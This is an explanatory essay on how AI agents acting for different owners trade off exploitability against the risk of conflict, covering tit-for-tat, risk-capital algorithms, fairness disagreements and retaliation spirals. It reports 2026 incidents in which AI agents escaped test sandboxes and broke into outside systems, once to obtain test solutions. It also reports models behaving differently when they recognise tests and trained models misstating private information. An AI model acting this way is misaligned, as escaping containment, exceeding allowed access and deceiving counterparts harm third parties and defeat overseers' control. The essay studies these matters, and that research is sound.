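# Accepting exploitability to reduce conflict risk among powerful AI agents

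## Background: repeated dilemmas, conflict and agents that act for others

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision. They increasingly deal with other agents whose owners want different things, and some of these dealings go wrong. An agent that retaliates against every harm is hard to exploit, but it can start or prolong a conflict. An agent that forgives avoids some conflicts, but others can exploit it. Game theorists studied this trade-off for decades before such agents existed, mostly with people, firms and states in mind.

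Suppose a parcel carrier and a warehouse company have linked their computer networks, and each has put an AI agent in charge of its own network. One night the carrier's agent detects thousands of requests from the warehouse's network that try old passwords and copy shipping records. The warehouse company may have ordered an attack, its agent may be doing a legitimate job badly, or a criminal may have broken into the warehouse's systems. The carrier's agent can retaliate by disabling the machines that send the requests, ask for an explanation and wait while the copying continues, or do nothing. If it retaliates and the requests were a mistake, the warehouse's agent now faces a real attack. If it does nothing and the attack was real, the thief gets the carrier's data and learns that it can steal from the carrier without retaliation.

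### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

The simplest model of the carrier's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. For the carrier, cooperating means keeping to the agreed use of the shared network, and defecting means abusing or damaging it. The table lists the agent's own payoff first, then the payoff of its counterpart, which is the human or machine agent it is dealing with.

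| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff (T = 5) and leaves the cooperator with the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward (R = 3), and mutual defection gives each the punishment (P = 1). In a single round, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects, so it is better whatever the counterpart does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing their own move alone.

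Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the reasoning, and researchers have studied the repeated game from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play the game a hundred times in a row, to see whether they would learn to settle on the equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

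In a repeated game, a player can base its next move on the counterpart's last one. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − w) points. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). One who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if w is at least 1/2, and at least as well as alternating if w is at least 2/3. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat therefore gives even a purely selfish counterpart a reason to cooperate, provided the expected number of rounds is at least three.

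The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such rules against each other in a computer tournament around 1980, using the payoffs above. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, for 200 moves a game. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won this tournament and a second one. It can never outscore its counterpart in an individual game, because it defects only after the counterpart has. It won on total points because it kept up long runs of mutual cooperation with programs that would cooperate and lost little to the others. Against a program that always defects, tit-for-tat gets 199 points in 200 moves and the defector gets 204. A player who always cooperated would get nothing against the same program, which would get 1,000.

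Tit-for-tat's success depended on how Axelrod arranged the tournament, the criterion for winning and the payoffs, so that success does not make it the best rule in general.

Agents that run on large language models can behave in a similar way. In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly pick numbers that determine their profits. The cooperative choice is 3.75 each, and the most profitable way to betray a counterpart who picks 3.75 is to pick 5.625. In round 6 the experimenters made one agent's counterpart pick 5.625, and the agent retaliated by moving to 5.0. In round 7 they made the counterpart drop to 2.5, a concession well below its fair share, and the agent returned to 3.75. The run doesn't show whether the agent would have gone back to cooperating without that concession. Near the end of the game, when little time remained for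 punishment, the agent moved up to 4.5.

Results like this should be read with some caution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that the classic games probably occur in the models' training data, that small changes in wording change the models' behaviour, and that models may act differently when they recognise a test. The foundation also doubted that language-model agents were goal-directed enough for their moves to count as strategy. The break-ins such agents carried out in 2026 have considerably weakened that doubt.

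### Mixed motives and conflict

The carrier and the warehouse company both profit from the link between them, but each would also like to get more out of it at the other's expense. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting because the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) hold that the vast majority of real strategic dealings are mixed-motive. They use "conflict" for any outcome in such a setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that another available outcome would have been better for at least one party and worse for none. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, and so does the exhaustion of a shared fishery, even if nobody intended harm.

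In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a conflict by this definition, since both players get 1 when they could have had 3. Exploitation, where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, is not a conflict, because any change that helps the loser takes something from the winner. Exploitation and conflict are therefore separate problems, and an agent can accept more exploitation to reduce conflict. Over many rounds, however, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, so the whole sequence is a conflict even though no single round is.

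Whether the theft was also a conflict depends on which other outcomes count as available. If the warehouse company gained a little from the stolen records and the carrier lost a great deal, both would have been better off if the carrier had paid the company a modest sum not to steal them. In that case the theft was a conflict, but only if the two could have made that deal.

Hammond and colleagues stress that agents can serve their owners faithfully and still end up in conflict, because the owners' interests diverge. Greater capability may not reduce this conflict. Better communication skills should help agents with the same goal coordinate, but agents with different goals may use those skills to gain an advantage over each other.

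### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

Something close to the carrier's situation occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how an autonomous agent system entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company did not know which model powered the system and described it as an attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking skill. The models had escaped an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broken in to get them.

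Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. This response stopped the harm without inflicting any, and it has no equivalent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can only cooperate or defect. A counter-attack on the apparent source might have hit an unrelated service, a risk nobody at Hugging Face could have known about at the time. OpenAI later found that its models had used an account on that service as a relay.

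Other automated intrusions are deliberate attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a November case in which, according to Google's threat researchers, criminals used an AI system to run the whole operation. An agent that assumed every automated break-in was an accident would have misjudged this case.

The injured party may also learn of the harm very late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. By September the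 attack was over, so a counter-measure could only have discouraged future attacks.

### How AI agents differ from people

A person who forgives a debt gives up their own money, but an AI agent acts on behalf of an individual, group or other entity, which Hammond and colleagues call its principal. If the carrier's agent lets a theft pass or starts a feud, the carrier and its customers bear the loss. This raises the question of who may authorise such losses, which does not come up when people forgive debts owed to them.

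Agents are also fast. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion held more than 17,000 events, and the company needed its own AI agents to reconstruct in hours what would normally have taken days. If both sides act at that pace, a long exchange of attacks can end before a manager who might have stopped it learns of it. Speed also has an advantage, because an agent that questions the other side's agent may get a reply within seconds, so waiting for an answer is much less of a disadvantage than it would be between two human offices.

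Developers settle most of an agent's conduct before deployment. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models and aims to make all their training consistent with it, but concedes that the models' behaviour may not always match. Users can add instructions later, but an agent's basic readiness to retaliate or forgive comes largely from training, and the developer has to choose it without seeing the situations in which it will matter. People who have been cheated once tend to become more careful, but an agent with a fixed policy may not, which would let a counterpart probe it for a weakness and then exploit that weakness repeatedly. A fixed policy can also make an agent's promises easier to believe.

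Finally, one trained model can run as many agents at once. Training a model costs far more than copying it, and Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use, leading to shared vulnerabilities and correlated failures. A trick that exploits one copy will probably work on the rest, and a misreading that leads one copy to retaliate needlessly can lead thousands to do the same. Some agents will also face counterparts that run on the same model.

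Copies of a model have already repeated the same error in one small case. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar. Four separate runs attacked that company without coordinating.

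However, copies that share tendencies do not always act alike. Another of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified its surroundings as real. When the researchers re-ran the model from earlier points in the same episode, it continued the attack in most trials. A single observed act of restraint is therefore weak evidence of how other copies would act.

### The price of a lower risk

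A comparison between two policies makes the central question precise. Take a firm policy, under which the agent answers every apparent attack, and a lenient one, under which it lets some of them pass. Let E be the additional loss from exploitation that the principal should expect under the lenient policy, averaged over everything that might happen and weighted by probability. Let L be the loss that a conflict would cause, and let p(firm) and p(lenient) be the probabilities of a conflict under each policy. Leniency is worth its price if

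E < [p(firm) − p(lenient)] × L.

Suppose a conflict with the warehouse company would cost the carrier $3 million, and leniency lowers the yearly chance of conflict from 2% to 1%. The carrier should then be willing to lose up to $30,000 a year in additional theft. If a conflict would cost only $1 million, the limit falls to $10,000.

An agent that cared nothing for the warehouse company could still have good reason to overlook some of its offences, because the inequality contains no term for the counterpart's welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise lists altruism and exploitability as separate properties of agents. Altruism concerns how readily an agent benefits others when doing so leaves it materially worse off, and exploitability concerns how easily others can take advantage of it. An agent may have either property without the other.

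The quantities in the inequality are hard to estimate and can change over time. Counterparts who notice that an agent is lenient may steal more, which raises E. They may even start conflicts that a firm policy would have prevented, in which case the right-hand side turns negative and leniency is not worthwhile however small E is. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could permanently ruin the principal. A designer can do more to bound E in advance than the other three quantities, by working out how much the worst possible counterpart could take from an agent following a given policy.

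## Exploitability, and why cooperation requires some of it

To measure how much a counterpart could take from an agent, game theorists use the payoff that the agent can secure on its own as a baseline. Suppose the carrier can cut its link to the warehouse company at any time and make a profit of $100,000 a month without it. If the carrier keeps the link and theft reduces its monthly profit to $90,000, trusting the warehouse company has cost it $10,000. If it makes $120,000 despite some theft, it is still better off than it would be alone.

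### The guaranteed payoff

Write U(σ, τ) for the total payoff that an agent can expect from a policy σ when its counterpart follows a policy τ. The guaranteed payoff v, also known as the minimax value, is the most that the agent can secure whatever its counterpart does:

v = max over σ of [ min over τ of U(σ, τ) ].

A policy's worst-case payoff is what the agent gets against the counterpart that leaves it with the least. The agent's guaranteed payoff is the highest worst-case payoff among the policies open to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating may yield 0, while defecting always yields at least 1. The guaranteed payoff is therefore 1 a round, or 100 over 100 rounds.

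Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call a policy safe if U(σ, τ) ≥ v for every τ. They call it ε-safe (epsilon-safe) if

U(σ, τ) ≥ v − ε for every τ.

Here ε is the amount the agent is prepared to lose. The exploitability of a policy is the smallest ε for which the policy is ε-safe. "Every τ" includes counterparts who would hurt themselves just to hurt the agent, so exploitability measures the worst-case loss, not the expected loss.

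People might call all four outcomes in the table below "exploitation", but only two leave the agent with less than its guaranteed 100 points.

| What happens over 100 rounds | Agent's total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bad round: tit-for-tat meets a counterpart who cooperates until the last round and then defects | 297 | 0 |
| Capped loss: tit-for-tat meets a counterpart who always defects | 99 | 1 |
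| Steady drain: an agent that always cooperates meets a counterpart who always defects | 0 | 100 |
| Unfair deal: the agent cooperates throughout, the counterpart only in every other round | 150 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point to a permanent defector whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. No other counterpart can make it lose more, so its exploitability is 1. The agent that always cooperates loses another point every round, and an agent that forgives a fixed share of defections also keeps losing points, but more slowly. The unfair deal gives the agent 150 points and its counterpart 400, but the agent still gets more than it could have guaranteed itself, so under the definition it loses nothing.

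### Why a safe agent never cooperates first

Any agent that makes the first cooperative move accepts some exploitability. If it cooperates with probability α in the first round and the counterpart defects, it expects to lose α × (P − S), where P is the payoff for mutual defection and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If the counterpart then defects forever, the agent gets at most P in each later round and never recovers the loss. An agent that accepts no exploitability (ε = 0) must therefore set α to zero. Two such agents never leave mutual defection, because each waits for the other to cooperate first.

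The restriction loosens once the agent is ahead of its guaranteed payoff. Safety depends on the total, so an agent that is 2 points ahead can risk those 2 points and remain safe. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes how the computer scientists Ganzfried and Sandholm used this idea to let a player take advantage of weak opponents. Their algorithms count the "gifts" that the player has received. Roman and colleagues later applied the same accounting to cooperation. They call the amount that an agent is willing to lose its "risk capital" and treat each cooperative move as an investment that may return more than it risked.

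The argument assumes a counterpart who answers cooperation with cooperation. If the agent cooperates with probability α in one round, its expected payoff in the next round exceeds v by d × α, where d depends on the payoffs and on how strongly the counterpart responds. Number the rounds from 0. In round k, the agent may risk its starting capital plus all the gains that have arrived so far, so the highest probability of cooperation that it can afford is

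α(k) = [ε + d × (α(0) + α(1) + … + α(k − 2))] / (P − S).

The sum stops at k − 2 because cooperation in round k − 1 pays off only in round k, after the agent has chosen its move. Subtracting the same expression for round k − 1 leaves a simple recursion:

α(k) = α(k − 1) + C × α(k − 2), where C = d / (P − S).

The permitted probability soon grows by a roughly constant factor Φ each round. This factor satisfies Φ² = Φ + C, which gives Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2.

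If C = 1, meaning that the agent gains as much in the next round as it risked in this one, and P − S = 1, then each permitted probability of cooperating is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence. An agent that starts with a risk of 0.01 may cooperate with probabilities 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.21, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.89, and after that with certainty. The growth factor approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. Growth at that rate from the start would take the agent from 0.01 to 1 in about ten rounds. Starting from 0.0001 would take about twenty, so reducing the initial risk by a factor of 100 only doubles the wait.

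C can be larger than 1 in ordinary cases. For example, suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the counterpart cooperates with the same probability that the agent used in the previous round. While the probabilities are small, each 0.01 of cooperation earns the agent about 0.04 in the next round. If the agent doubles its cooperation in that round, it risks 0.02 and keeps a net gain of 0.02. C is then 2, and the formula gives a growth factor of exactly 2.

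Roman and colleagues use the recursion to derive a lower bound on how much payoff an agent gives up by being ε-safe. Against a counterpart who rewards cooperation, an ε-safe agent falls short of the best possible total by at least the amount it misses while building up its risk capital. If the assumption about returns holds exactly, some ε-safe policy loses no more than this. The amount stops growing once the agent has enough risk capital to cooperate with certainty. If the buildup takes ten rounds, it matters little in a game of a thousand rounds, but in a game of ten the agent never reaches full cooperation.

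The cap on losses applies to one counterpart at a time. An agent that risks $1 on each of 10,000 counterparts risks $10,000 in total, and a thief who can return under new names can take another dollar each time. The argument also requires losses to be small and recoverable through later gains, so it fails where a single betrayal could ruin the principal.

### Risk capital in practice

Roman and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm called ARCTIC. An ARCTIC agent acts as if its counterpart were the worst possible one with probability 1 − ε and one who rewards cooperation with probability ε, and it plays its best response to that mixture. After each round, it raises ε by the amount its expected payoff exceeded the guaranteed payoff, or lowers ε by the shortfall, with ε capped at 1. A defection lowers ε and makes the agent more likely to defect in turn, so it retaliates much as tit-for-tat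 does. When ε is high, the agent seldom punishes a single defection, so its leniency depends on the counterpart's record.

They trained neural networks to play 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Mutual cooperation in every round earns each player 75 points. Mutual defection earns each 25, which is also the total a player can guarantee itself by always defecting. The cooperative learner in the table had trained with a counterpart that rewarded cooperation and had no safeguard against defectors.

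| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Cooperative learner | 55.2 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| ARCTIC, maximum starting capital | 45.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |

The cooperative learner ended 15 points below its guaranteed payoff against the defector, and ARCTIC ended 0.2 points below. Giving ARCTIC the maximum starting capital lowered its score against the defector by another 0.2 points and raised its score with a copy of itself by 11 points. The extra capital therefore raises ARCTIC's average score if at least about one in sixty counterparts is a similar agent and the rest are defectors. This ratio is rough because each score comes from only three training runs.

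ARCTIC's scores with itself are well below 75, although the theory predicts near-complete cooperation over so many rounds. This is partly because training taught the agents to expect a reward for cooperating only half the time. Even the cooperative learner, which took no precautions, scored only 55 with a copy of itself.

Caution lowered scores far more in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters get 1 each if they both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts a hare gets 0.75 if the other hunts the stag and 0.25 otherwise. Two ordinary learners scored 99.5 each over 100 rounds, while two ARCTIC agents without starting capital scored 27. With the maximum starting capital, ARCTIC scored 73 with itself. Against a counterpart who always hunted hares, it still scored 24.6, while the ordinary learner got almost nothing. A designer who insisted on zero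 exploitability in this game would give up most of the benefit of cooperation.

Roman and colleagues list several limits of ARCTIC. It requires knowing the guaranteed payoff and having a clear notion of what counts as cooperation, and both are hard to obtain outside small games. It protects an agent from falling far below its guaranteed payoff, but a greedy counterpart can keep the agent just above that level and take nearly all of the surplus. When there are several ways to cooperate, agents may fail to settle on the same one.

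### Agents with different ideas of fairness

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know what cooperation would look like, but many real dealings are bargaining problems, in which several agreements would benefit both sides and each side prefers a different one. Suppose the carrier and the warehouse company must settle on one of two delivery schedules, B or S, and gain nothing unless their agents pick the same one. The payoffs below, with the carrier's first, come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which uses an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky.

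| | Warehouse picks B | Warehouse picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier picks B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Carrier picks S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The carrier can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by randomising, and the warehouse company can guarantee itself 2/3. Agreeing on either schedule gives both sides more than that, so the guaranteed payoffs do not help them choose. Principles of fairness do, but different principles lead to different choices. Maximising the total payoff favours Schedule B, which gives 5 against 4 for Schedule S. Maximising the payoff of whoever is worse off favours Schedule S, which gives that side 2 instead of 1. A third principle, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It favours tossing a coin that both sides can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5, while either schedule alone gives a product of 4.

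A principle is impartial if its verdict stays the same when the players swap places. If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for one schedule and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss. Asymmetric games allow what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement, where each side follows a defensible principle and the principles conflict. They distinguish this from unreasonableness. If one possible agreement gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial principle would support the second, so a player who insisted on it could not appeal to fairness.

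Stastny and colleagues tested how much harm such disagreement does by training agents separately, using learning methods already known to produce cooperation, and then pairing them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paired agents cooperated with each other. In the bargaining games, pairs with the same principle did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different principles did much worse.

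In one of the bargaining games, two agents collected coins on a grid. They could take some coins only by stepping on them together, which gave the highest total payoff but favoured one of the two. A principle that takes inequality into account would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own. Agents that maximised the total payoff classified some of these moves as defection and retaliated, although neither side had tried to cheat.

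As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tested an agent with a list of acceptable principles. When its counterpart departs from the expected behaviour, the agent checks whether another principle on its list could justify the move. If so, it picks a principle from the list again at random, and otherwise it punishes the move. Pairs of such agents came close to the best attainable outcomes, and coordination failed only when their lists had no principle in common. Results improved considerably even when only one of the two agents worked this way.

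This kind of flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If an agent accepts either principle and its counterpart accepts only one, they will end up following that one. In the delivery schedule example, a warehouse agent that insists on S gets it, and the carrier earns 2 when it might have earned 4. Similarly, an agent that guesses what its counterpart considers fair and goes along with it can be exploited by any counterpart that doesn't do the same. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents that are better at avoiding bargaining failure are also easier to exploit, and that their method cannot remove this tradeoff.

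The tradeoff gives principals a difficult choice when they commission their agents. If two flexible agents are equally likely to end up with either schedule, the two principals face the following payoffs.

| | Warehouse's agent is flexible | Warehouse's agent is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Carrier's agent is rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Either principal does better by sending a rigid agent if the other side's agent is more than two-thirds likely to be flexible, and the advantage grows with that likelihood. When a third of the agents on each side are rigid, a rigid agent no longer has an advantage over a flexible one, and one pairing in nine ends without agreement.

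Even when a rigid counterpart exploits it, the carrier's flexible agent gets 2 points, which is more than its guaranteed 4/3. Two rigid agents would get nothing. The flexible agent can also leave unreasonable principles off its list, so that it concedes nothing to a counterpart who demands the split of 1 and 11. This protection depends on knowing the counterpart's payoffs. The agents in the experiments knew these, but a real counterpart could misstate them to make a greedy demand look fair.

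Language models have trouble with the same kind of game. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperate readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Bach or Stravinsky. Good results in the Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore weak evidence of how two models would divide a surplus.

### Training language models for robust cooperation

Many language models cooperate without any special training, and some do so regardless of how their counterpart behaves. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against generous and extortionate counterparts. An extortionate counterpart cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player and keeps the larger share of the payoff for itself. The two models with ordinary instruction training cooperated about as much with extortionate counterparts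 as with generous ones. One of them, Llama 3.1, cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

The three models that reason at length before answering were harder to exploit. On average, they cooperated with extortionists 29 percentage points less, but these games tended to end in mutual defection. In their written reasoning, the models often compared the payoffs of a single round and ignored the rest of the game. When Jung and colleagues reminded one of them, Qwen3-8B, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate counterparts widened from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder did not help an instruction-trained model.

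People adjust their cooperation to circumstances in a way that several models do not. In a human dataset that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison, cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with changing partners. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, and Llama and Phi models cooperated more with changing partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation of this sort may give false reassurance about safety. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, similarly cautions that simply encouraging models to be more prosocial may not hold up against real incentives and growing capabilities.

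Further training can remove the cooperation altogether. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. They used standard reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. The models became greedy in all three games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, players divide coins, and each knows only half of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they have to talk before making proposals. The models told the truth about their private information and then proposed to take all the coins.

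By contrast, agents trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards did as well as possible with each other, but greedy agents took the maximum from them. Commercial models had no reliable defence against exploitation either. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 training steps, sometimes by misstating its own private information. Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once because of its cost.

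They had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment. Standard reinforcement learning scores an action only by whether it earned the agent more than expected. Advantage Alignment also counts the action's effect on the counterpart, weighted by how well the agent has done in the game so far. If the agent has done better than expected, training favours actions that help the counterpart, and if the agent has done worse, training favours actions that hurt the counterpart. As in ARCTIC, past gains lead to more cooperation, but Advantage Alignment doesn't guarantee a limit on losses.

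In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with this method learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a permanent defector. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative agents and almost always defected against greedy ones. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat them, but the new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher payoff. That test used only agents from the six of the eight training runs that had reached high joint payoffs. Agents from the other two runs had not learned to cooperate well, so a developer would have to test each trained agent before relying on it.

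In the item-splitting game without communication, Advantage Alignment produced a harsher policy, under which one defection could lead to defection for the rest of the game. Such an agent is hard to exploit, but it can turn a single misunderstanding into a lasting conflict. A developer who measured only exploitability would miss this problem.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) takes another approach, training models to maximise their payoff minus weighted penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to others. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight on exploitability is 2.4, so a policy that is one point more exploitable has to score 2.4 points more elsewhere to be worth learning.

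Their results from a negotiation over several items show why a penalty may be necessary. Before any training, hostile counterparts had an average advantage of 0.06 points over Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Arumugam and colleagues then trained the model to imitate examples of expert play, which taught it to concede on every item, and the advantage rose to 6.03. Training with the penalties reduced the advantage to 0.14, and the model's payoff against ordinary counterparts ended 81% above its original level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the hostile counterparts' advantage over a small Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 1.25.

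These scores are averages over a fixed set of hostile strategies, so they may understate what the worst possible counterpart could do. The improvement can also be temporary. In a simplified poker game, the Qwen model's measured exploitability was zero after 75 training steps but was higher at the end of training than at the start.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google which suggest that vulnerability to extortion can help agents learn to cooperate. The agents were small networks that read the history of a game much as language models read text. The first agent trained against many random fixed strategies and learned to recognise its counterpart's strategy and adapt within a single game. A second agent trained against a frozen copy of the first and learned to extort it. When two extortionists then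 trained against each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against other learners, or if they received a description of their counterpart in advance and so did not need to adapt during the game. An agent that ignores its counterpart's behaviour cannot be extorted, but it also cannot be led into cooperation. The result is encouraging for language models, since they also adapt to what they have just read, but Weis and colleagues have not shown that it carries over to them.

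An agent may also be able to teach its counterparts to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns two policies at once and switches between them according to its counterpart's conduct. It cannot observe the counterpart's payoff, so it estimates what it would earn itself in the counterpart's position. The cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected payoff, and the adversarial policy subtracts it. By switching at the right moments, a single such agent got ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The adversarial policy goes beyond self-protection, because the agent will give up some of its own payoff to reduce its counterpart's, so switching to it by mistake could do more damage than refusing to cooperate.

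Morri and colleagues limited their work to two players because an agent with only one counterpart knows who defected. The carrier's agent cannot be sure who is responsible for the requests it receives from the warehouse's network.

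## How retaliation spirals start and how much forgiveness stops them

Tit-for-tat works well when each player sees exactly what the other did, but the carrier's agent often doesn't. Suppose it mistakes a nightly backup by the warehouse's agent for theft and disables a server in response. The warehouse's agent, which also plays tit-for-tat, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in the next round. By then the carrier's agent has gone back to cooperating because it saw nothing wrong in the meantime, so the retaliation looks unprovoked to it too.

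### How one mistake echoes

In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the only mistake is the carrier's defection in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carrier** | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **Warehouse** | C | C | D | C | D | C |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each side now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and nothing in the rule ends the alternating defections, though another mistake might. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both agents go back to cooperating. But if the other agent defects by accident, both defect in every round until there is another mistake.

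To find the long-run average, suppose that each intended move turns into its opposite with a small probability e. The carrier's move in round 1 determines the warehouse's move in round 2, which determines the carrier's move in round 3, and so on. The warehouse's move in round 1 starts another chain of the same sort, and the two chains never affect each other. Along each chain the move flips with probability e every round, so a chain that started with cooperation is at cooperation after n rounds with probability

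1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)ⁿ.

This approaches 1/2 for any nonzero e, however small. Each round combines one move from each chain, so in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The players' average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

The error rate only determines how quickly this happens. With 1% errors, the chain's lead over 1/2 halves about every 34 rounds, and with 0.1% errors, about every 350 rounds. A game of ten rounds will usually end before the damage is serious, but two networks that interact thousands of times a day will reach the long-run average quickly. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even arbitrarily little noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance.

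Errors are worse when both agents' detectors sometimes raise false alarms but never miss a real attack. These errors turn cooperation into defection and never the reverse, so both chains eventually get stuck at defection and each player gets 1 point a round. Two tit-for-tat players may therefore do better with detectors that occasionally miss an attack than with detectors that catch every one.

### Why both sides believe they are only getting even

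Feuds can also grow when nobody is mistaken about who did what. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. A motor began the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a letter. Each person had instructions to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

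The force grew by an average of 38% per turn. Over eight turns it rose by 3.2 newtons, more than twelve times the force of the first press, and the rise was statistically significant in every pair.

To find the cause, the researchers tested another twelve people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they pushed on the finger directly, but came much closer when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause and dampens the sensation, so a self-made push feels about half as strong as the same push from outside. Participants who pressed too hard were therefore honestly reporting what they felt.

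If both sides overshoot by 38%, a simple calculation shows that the blows stop growing once each side aims to return no more than about 72% of what it felt. If only one side corrects, it has to aim for about 52%, because it must offset the other side's overshoot as well as its own.

Software agents don't have this reflex, but their data may give them a similar bias. The carrier's agent has detailed logs of the damage to its own network but little information about the damage its counter-measures did to the warehouse's network. If it estimates both from the data it has, it will underestimate the harm it causes.

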